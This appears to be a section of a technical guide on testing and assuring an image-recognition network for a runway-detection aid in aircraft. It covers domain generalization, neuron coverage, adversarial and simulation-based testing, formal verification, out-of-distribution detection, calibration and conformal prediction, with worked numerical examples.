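After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did worse in new environments than it did with no further training. One explanation, from a 2021 paper by Kumar and colleagues, is that the new last layer starts with random weights, and its early mistakes cause large, unnecessary changes to features that were already good. Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network, but this raised the average only to 66.3%.

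Methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state did much better. MIRO preserves information from the pretrained features, and CLIPood averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. By contrast, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that forcing invariance on CLIP risks erasing what the model learned in pretraining. DomainBed's finding that ERM matches the specialised methods therefore does not hold for models like CLIP, though the alignment method CORAL still has no advantage over ERM.

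Lyou and colleagues' method trains the network to match each image to a fixed text description of its class and to represent images of the same class similarly. It scores close to a network trained on the new environment. The text may be only part of the reason, because using random anchors in place of the descriptions also beat the previous best method on one dataset, by 76.6% to 74.4%. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data may have included images like those in the benchmarks.

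Pretraining helps most when the pretrained model already matches images well to their correct labels. Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how well the original CLIP model did this. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. On images from wildlife cameras at new locations, it scored 58.5%, while a network trained on images from all the locations scored 92.4%. Approach photographs are probably closer to the wildlife images, because they are rare on the web. If so, filming more airports would help the runway team more than a better training method.

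### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks with ERM on their own version of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 95% of training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. When the background had matched in every training image, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

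The last layer adds up the features with different weights, so changing those weights can be enough to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the runway network's score is 1 × markings + 2 × horizon, and a positive score means "runway". A motorway seen during descent has a markings value of −1 and a horizon value of +1, so it scores +1 and the network mistakes it for a runway. If retraining lowers the horizon's weight to 0.1, the score becomes −0.9 and the network correctly rejects the motorway.

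Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the network, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests of reliance on shortcuts, with a fraction of the computation. Hill and colleagues later found that the benefit comes mainly from balancing the groups. Retraining on new images with the same imbalance as the training data gave no improvement over ERM.

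Developers without group labels can give more weight to images that the first network classified poorly. In one method that Hill and colleagues describe, an image's weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Wrongly labelled images would also get high weights, so developers need to check the labels first.

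Last-layer retraining fails if the network never learned the real feature, which can happen when the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly and is much simpler than the real feature. *BiasFlow* (2026) also notes that the earlier layers can still encode the shortcut. If the team later retrains the last layer on skewed data, the network may start to rely on the shortcut again.

### Adapting the network in use

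Test-time adaptation changes some of a model's parameters while it is running, using the unlabelled images it receives. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that its method improved on unadapted CLIP in all 14 test environments, including gains of 4.0 points on clip art and 3.0 on sketches.

Without labels, many such methods train the model towards its own confident predictions, which helps only if those predictions are mostly right. If the runway network confidently outlines taxiways as runways at night, adaptation could reinforce the error. Adaptation also changes the network after the team has tested it. It is safer to adapt the network on the ground with recorded images and then test it as a new version.

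### Choosing a method for a real project

| Method | What has to be true | How the runway team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Only the mix of conditions changes | Get the mix from flight schedules and compare the error within each condition on some labelled airline images |
| Group DRO | The team has defined the groups that matter | Tag the images and look for patterns in the errors that the tags miss |
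| IRM or alignment | The environments share a stable rule and there are enough of them | Very difficult, because nobody can count the unstable features |
| Augmentation | The alterations resemble the real change | Compare errors on altered images with errors on real ones |
| Pretraining | The model already understands similar images | Test it on approach images before fine-tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | The network has learned the real feature | Retrain on balanced images, then test where the shortcut misleads |
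| Adaptation in use | Most answers are already right in the new conditions | Label a sample of images from those conditions |

A suitable method still has settings that the team must choose, such as λ in IRM. On Colored MNIST, predicting from colour gives 85% accuracy on validation images from the training environments, while predicting from shape gives 75%. Choosing settings by validation score can therefore favour a model that relies on colour, the shortcut that the method was meant to remove. In DomainBed, IRM averaged 51.8% on this dataset when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings that way, about the same as ERM. When they chose settings using images from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

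Another option is to choose the settings that do best on average in leave-one-domain-out tests. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) recommend this in *Finding lost DG*, combined with ERM and a penalty on complexity. Choosing settings this way assumes that the new environment is a typical draw from the same wider collection as the training environments. In DomainBed, ERM scored 63.8% with this method and 67.0% with ordinary validation, but Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between them. Leaving out whole airports is still sensible for the runway team if new airports are the main change it expects.

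It would be better to label some images from the new conditions and use them only to choose between networks. In the fleet with half its landings at night, network A has an error rate of 5.5% and network B has one of 3.0%. If the networks' errors are independent, B would make fewer errors than A on a set of 500 independent images about 97% of the time.

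## Testing and verifying the network before release

A held-out test set would need more images than anyone can collect to show that a network's failure rate is very low. Engineers therefore also search for failures deliberately, and they can prove some properties mathematically instead of testing for them.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug. For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect tests to meet a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

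Code coverage measures reveal little about a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same lines run for every image, so a single photograph covers nearly all of them. The learned behaviour is in the parameters, which these measures do not examine.

Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a small unit of the network that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. For a chosen threshold t,

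neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A standard test set of 10,000 images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three networks that read handwritten digits. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

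Other researchers soon added finer criteria. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares these criteria with a version of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for networks. Its examples include TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

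### The evidence against neuron coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They started with two algorithms that search for small image changes that make a network wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. This gave them 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, which classified digits and small photographs or steered a car. They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties:

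| Property of the test images | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They make the network fail | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| They look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal when generating tests.

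A "failure" in this study is a successful attack on the network, which may have little to do with errors on ordinary photographs. However, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of 19 empirical studies, describes similar results for ordinary images. In one of these studies, from 2019, coverage had no significant correlation with the error rate on natural inputs. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that retraining networks on test images that had raised coverage gave no better results than retraining them on test images that had not.

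Newer criteria also have problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a 2023 criterion that measures how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Adding a test should never lower coverage, but it can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

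Kim and colleagues also defend coverage in general, arguing that a weak correlation with failures does not by itself discredit a criterion, because a set of tests containing only extreme cases may find many faults while covering little. This is a fair point, but there is still no clear evidence that high neuron coverage makes a network safer. The runway team will learn more from gaps in its coverage of the ODD. If it finds that it has no images of wet runways at night, it knows what to film, which is usually not true if it finds that neuron 4,112 never exceeded 0.5.

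### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks that a known change in the input produces the expected change in the output. If the runway team shifts an image 20 pixels to the right, the outline should shift by the same amount. If it darkens the image slightly, the outline should stay where it is. These tests need no labels, so the team can run them on every image from an airline's flights.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two early examples of testing for self-driving cars. DeepTest applied changes such as rotation to road images and checked the predicted steering angle. DeepRoad used an image generator to add rain or snow to road images.

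If the expected relation is correct, every violation means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Therefore

violation rate ≤ error on the original images + error on the altered images

If violations occur on 2% of images, the two error rates must add up to at least 2%. But a violation rate of zero does not show that errors are rare, because a network that wrongly outlines the taxiway in both images passes the test.

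DeepXplore does not need labelled test images because it searches for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, so it misses errors that all the networks share.

The expected relation between a change to the image and the change in the output can be wrong. Mirroring an approach image should mirror the runway outline, but it also moves the lights that show pilots the correct glide path, which are normally on the left of the runway, so a failure on the mirrored image may not matter in real use. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2023 study found that automatic test generators often changed an image so much that its original label was no longer correct. Another study found that generators produce many redundant failures and recommended reporting which transformations cause errors. If the runway network fails on 5,000 blurred images,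 the team has probably found only one weakness.

### Searching for failures

If the team has access to the network's parameters, it can calculate which small change to each pixel would increase the loss fastest. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

An adversarial example is an image that has been altered to cause an error, often in a way people cannot see. One method moves every pixel up or down by ε, in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

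Yang and colleagues found that these methods uncovered more failures than methods guided by coverage. But retraining a network on the failures found by one kind of method did not fix those found by the other. The runway team should therefore not treat a successful repair as evidence that other weaknesses are gone.

A search program can also look for failures in a flight simulator. It varies the height of the sun, the wetness of the runway and the aircraft's position, moving towards settings where the outline the network draws overlaps least with the actual runway. This finds dangerous combinations much faster than random sampling, but it does not show how often they occur. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed them.

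### Simulating rare conditions more often

Importance sampling estimates a network's overall failure rate by simulating rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results to correct for this. Each result's weight is the condition's probability in use divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose glare from a wet runway occurs in 1 in 1,000 landings, and the network fails in 10% of those landings and no others. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the team would expect one failure, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would be as large as the estimate.

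Now suppose half the simulated landings have glare. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The team would expect 500 failures, and the estimate would be

500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000.

The standard error is now about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.3 million landings to be this precise, so importance sampling is about 530 times faster.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the team has missed another source of failures. Suppose the network also mistakes a river for a runway in one in 10,000 landings without glare, which doubles the true failure rate. There is a 61% chance that the 5,000 simulated landings without glare contain no such failure. The team would then report about half the true rate and still calculate a standard error of 4%.

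In 2023 Feng and colleagues applied this approach to automated driving in a paper in *Nature*. They used machine learning to train the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to matter. Most driving is uneventful, and leaving the uneventful moments out of the training made it practical to learn such rare moves. They then used weights to convert the results into a crash rate for normal traffic. Testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. That speed-up would reduce the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

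Feng and colleagues also drove a real automated car on test tracks and added virtual vehicles to what its software perceived. Using a real car removes some doubts about the simulated one, but the estimated crash rate still depends on how well the model of normal traffic matches real drivers.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Test results can differ between simulators, and between simulation and the real world. In 2021 Borg and colleagues tested the same pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and found notably different safety violations. Stocco and colleagues later compared a small physical self-driving car with its simulated copy. Many test results carried over, but differences between the real and virtual worlds made some tests unreliable.

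The runway team can measure the gap by recreating real approaches in its simulator and comparing the network's answers on each pair of images. For approaches like these,

failure rate in reality ≤ failure rate in simulation + rate at which the answers differ

If the network's answers differ on 3% of matched pairs of simulated and real approaches, a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only that the real rate is below about 3%. Even if the answers agree on all 300 of 300 pairs, the rule of three still allows a difference rate of up to 1%. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 this way, the team would need tens of thousands of matched real approaches, which removes much of the advantage of simulation. Simulators are more convincing as a way to find failures that the team can then try to reproduce in flight.

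### Proving that small changes are harmless

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a defined set. The most common property is local robustness. For a given image x and a permitted change ε, it requires that

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel i, the correct class has the highest score.

Testing every slightly altered version of an image is impossible. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to two levels in either direction, there are 5³⁰⁷² possible versions.

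Verifiers instead calculate limits on what each neuron can output, layer by layer. This is called bound propagation, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how it works. Its inputs are two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, and it calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂,

where a positive score means "runway". Replacing negative values with zero, as both neurons do, is a common operation called ReLU. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the score is 2.

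Suppose each input can change by ε = 0.6, so both lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The simplest method tracks only the range of each quantity:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and so does h₁.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.2.
- The score is at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

Since this limit is negative, the method cannot prove the property. The limit is too low because h₁ is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and then h₂ is 0 instead of 1.2.

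A better method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Between −1.2 and 1.2, the graph of h₂ never rises above the straight line ½(x₁ − x₂) + 0.6. The score is therefore at least

x₁ + x₂ − ½(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6 = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − 0.6,

which is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.2. This proves that the answer stays "runway".

For ε = 0.8, even the straight line is too loose, and the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise the score is 2x₂. In both cases the score is at least 0.4.

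| ε | Lowest score from ranges | From straight lines | From splitting into cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The property is false for ε = 1.1 because the input (0.5, −0.1) is a counterexample, with a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Splitting is exact for networks like this one, but each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Modern verifiers therefore use straight-line bounds wherever they can and split only where necessary.

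### ACAS Xu

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 small networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition allowed 116 seconds per check in 2026.

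The property about an approaching aircraft covers a whole range of encounters, not just small changes to a recorded one. Engineers can write it down because the inputs are physical quantities, but the runway team cannot describe every possible photograph of a wet runway at night as a range of pixel values.

Correct advice at every moment does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because each piece of advice affects the network's next input. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for tools that analyse a network together with the system it controls.

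### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 verification tools on 3,618 checks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Because the tools can contain bugs, the contest includes problems with known answers. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

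The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 checks, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and were right on only about 60% of unaltered images.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Each colour value ranges from 0 to 255.

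| Test images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network may not be less robust than the standard one. Depending on the undecided images, its true robustness to two-level changes could be between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network. The loss of ordinary accuracy is clearer, since the best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 was 98.4% accurate.

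Developers can also measure robustness by attacking a network and counting the images it still classifies correctly. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight levels. This is about twice the certified figure, but it comes from different networks, and a stronger attack might find more errors. Bartoldson's group predicted that robustness would level off at around 90% as networks and datasets grew, partly because some attacks change the picture so much that people misjudge it too.

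### What a robustness proof leaves out

Fog changes an image much more than these proofs cover. If light fog replaces 20% of the light from each point with white, a dark pixel goes from 50 to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 255 = 91. This is a change of 41 levels, compared with one to eight in the table.

Some proofs describe the change in physical terms, but the changes they allow are still tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition tests whether an indoor robot's network still recognises an object after the camera turns by 0.00025 degrees or moves by about 0.01 mm, a distance an aircraft on approach covers in less than a millionth of a second.

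Another approach is to connect the network to an image generator and verify the two together. The competition includes a digit classifier with a generator that slants the digits, and a taxiing controller with a generator that draws the view from the aircraft's position. A proof can then cover every slant or position in a range. For the runway aid, a generator with a fog setting could allow a proof about all fog up to a certain density. But the proof would apply only to the generator's images, so the team would again have to show that those images match reality.

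A proof of local robustness also covers only the region around one image. Even if the team proved local robustness for all 10,000 of its test images, a photograph of a new airport would almost certainly lie outside all of those regions. Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it has the same margin of error as ordinary accuracy and does not account for the shift gap.

Finally, many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues report that rounding can change whether an input very close to the limit counts as a counterexample. The runway team should therefore verify the version of the network that will run in the aircraft, including its rounding, not just the version the team trained.

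### Choosing between statistical, formal and empirical methods

EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, by Galibert and colleagues, compares three families of methods. Statistical methods calculate performance measures on a test set. Formal methods include the proofs described above. Empirical methods rely partly on human judgement, such as field trials or experts who review the outputs. Part of the comparison is as follows:

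| Purpose | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained network | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Bias and variance | Suitable | Not well suited | Not well suited |
| Unusual or extreme cases | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods | Possible for specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Whether the network relies on relevant features | Not suitable | Suitable alongside empirical methods | Expert judgement |
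| Whether the system can reach a dangerous state | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Large networks and input spaces | Possible by sampling | Possible, but only locally | Needs human effort |

EASA uses "stability" when referring to ordinary variations in the input and "robustness" when referring to adverse conditions. International standards usually call both "robustness", so a reviewer needs to check which meaning an applicant intends.

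The table gives the project's judgement before its experiments, not a ranking based on test results. It rates formal methods as suitable for checking whether a system can reach a dangerous state, which is realistic for ACAS Xu but not yet for a large network that receives photographs. Galibert and colleagues note that most provable properties are local, except when the network has few inputs. They recommend combining methods. After trying them on aviation tasks and on examples from space, cars and healthcare, they conclude that EASA's robustness requirements can be applied in practice.

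They suggest that empirical methods may be enough only for less critical uses, because such methods provide less confidence than statistics or proofs. But the runway team still needs flight trials, since only real approaches can reveal a fault that is missing from both its images and its simulator. The team could use searches and simulation to choose which approaches to fly, and reserve formal proofs for narrow properties such as tolerance of sensor noise.

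## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

Flight trials cannot include every kind of image that the runway network will receive in service. The team can therefore add an OOD detector, which scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most detectors reuse numbers that the trained network already computes, so the network does not need retraining.

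### Four ways to score an image

Suppose the runway network also classifies the strip ahead as a runway, a taxiway or a road. For each class, it computes a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z over all three classes. If the logits are 4 for runway, 1 for taxiway and 0 for road, the probability of "runway" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

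**Maximum softmax probability**, the simplest score, is the probability the model assigns to the most likely class, here 94%. A low value triggers the alarm.

**Energy** uses the sum that softmax divides by:

energy = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃) = −ln 58.3 = −4.07

If all three logits were lower by 3, the probability of "runway" would still be 94%, but the energy would rise to −1.07. High energy means weak evidence for every class, even when the softmax probability of one class is high.

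**Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's features, the numbers in its last internal layer. It measures how far an image's features φ lie from the average features μ of the nearest class:

d² = minimum over classes of (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here Σ describes how the features vary within a class. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature only has d² = 4, while one that differs by 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second has d² = 1 + 25 = 26. The second image is closer to the average in ordinary distance but far more unusual. If the features follow bell curves, 14% of images in the class have a d² above 4, and about two in a million have one above 26. *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) compares distances of this kind as ways to reject satellite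 images from places unlike those in the training data.

**Disagreement in an ensemble** requires several networks, usually trained from different random seeds. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

If two networks both give "runway" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it come from disagreement.

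### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

An unfamiliar image is not always one that the network gets wrong:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An ordinary approach by day | A runway in low sun |
| Unfamiliar image | A new airport with a standard runway | A closed runway marked with a painted cross, outlined as if it were open |

An ideal OOD detector flags every unfamiliar input, but the pilot needs a warning about unsafe ones. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should keep working under a black ceiling because the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. They would like detectors to ignore changes that don't affect the task, but designing such a detector requires knowing which features matter.

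The runway team should therefore test its detector both on images of things absent from the training data and on images the network gets wrong, because a good result on one test is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but also flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 frames:

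- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. At ten frames a second, an approach from 6 km to 1 km takes about 70 seconds and produces about 35 false alarms. A pilot would soon learn to ignore them. Half the alarms would be correct if the detector flagged only about 1 familiar frame in 1,000.

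The team could set the alarm to sound only after three flagged frames in a row. If the detector's mistakes were independent from frame to frame, and unfamiliar conditions lasted at least three frames, 87% of alarms would be correct. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that wrongly flags an odd cloud in one frame will probably flag it in the next two as well. The team therefore has to measure the false alarm rate per approach on recorded flights.

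### Results on public benchmarks

Researchers usually set the threshold so that a detector flags 5% of familiar images, as in the example, and report the share of unfamiliar images it misses. Current detectors often miss far more than 5%. OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, includes NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector that compares each image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other words. It misses 61% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, despite an AUC of 0.84.

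Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 mislabelled ImageNet validation images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small aquarium fish labelled "electric ray". They tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best detector for each network still missed between 64% and 80% of the images. On NINCO, the miss rate of the best of these networks was 3.8 times lower. The study also covered models that use text, but no combination of detector and model missed fewer than 51% of the new images. Many of these images are close relatives of a known class, so the test measures how detectors handle near misses rather than every kind of unfamiliar image.

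Some published results are also too optimistic because developers fit the detector to examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared detectors fitted and tested on different images from the same unfamiliar dataset with detectors tested on a dataset left out of the fitting. The table gives average AUCs:

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
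|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weights for all features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best on the kinds of unfamiliar image used to fit it did worse on a new kind than a detector with no fitting. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising the dataset, as in Name That Dataset. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise reports that several detectors are biased towards particular datasets. The runway team should test its detector on kinds of unfamiliar image that were not used to fit it, for example by fitting it with images of snow and testing it on smoke.

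### When detection is possible in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap, no algorithm that sees only familiar data can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data.

Suppose hazy images make up 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, accepting hazy images causes errors on 0.05% of all images, while flagging them causes errors on about 10%. If half of all images are unfamiliar, accepting hazy images causes errors on 25%, while flagging them causes errors on only 5%. The best rule differs between the two cases even though the training data are the same. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the theory to AUC, which does not depend on how common unfamiliar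 images are, and again found cases where learning is impossible.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this is true even with no limit on the type of detector or the amount of data, which disproved a conjecture by Fang's group. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar images might lie in them.

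Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar image is at least a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept an image only if it is less than τ from a training image. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But making them rare can take an enormous amount of data. If familiar images fill a cube with sides of length 1 in a space of 20 features, and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 5²⁰ images, or about 95 trillion. Real images probably fill much less of the space, so they may need fewer. The method still requires knowing τ, and nobody can tell the runway team what it is.

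Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style, but that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task does not require, and the National Academies call deep networks "lazy" in this sense. If no training image shows a closed runway, the network may never learn to represent the painted cross that marks it. The network would then compute the same features for closed and open runways, so no score based on those features could be used to distinguish them.

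Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, the AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

Some researchers argue that scores based on a network's outputs are flawed because they measure doubt about which known class is right. A photograph of two known objects can therefore be flagged as unfamiliar, while an unfamiliar object that strongly resembles one class can be missed. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, these scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

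Li and colleagues also examined several remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples used in training.
- Larger networks with broader pretraining did better. Even for the largest, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate their features.

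They call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Their case against ensembles is also weaker than it appears. They argue that with unlimited training data the networks would all agree, so disagreement could no longer reveal unfamiliar images. This happened in their experiment, but they varied only a linear last layer. Unlimited daytime images would not determine a whole network's output on night images, so networks trained from different seeds can still disagree on them.

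The main objection still applies to a narrow classifier like the runway network. It also raises the question of whether the team wants an alarm at all, since a correct outline of a runway at dusk is more useful than a warning that the light is unusual.

### Calibration

A pilot or another part of the aircraft's software can also use the network's confidence directly if the network is calibrated. The National Academies define calibration as stated probabilities matching actual frequencies, so 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence should be right.

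Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "runway" falls from 94% to 74%. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

Calibration depends on the distribution of inputs. If the network gave every image a confidence of 98.55%, it would be perfectly calibrated on the original mix of day and night images, where its error rate is 1.45%. In the airline's fleet, it would be right only 94.5% of the time. Even when calibrated, these confidence scores would be useless for spotting errors, because every image gets the same one. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data should be as close as possible to those met in use.

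### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, could draw a band around the runway aid's outline that contains the runway's true edge in 95% of images:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one, measure the largest distance in pixels between the predicted edge and the true edge.
3. Sort the distances and take the 950th smallest as the width of the band on each side of the outline.

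The method works for any network, though an inaccurate one gets a wide band. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 images and the new one is equally probable. The new image's error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

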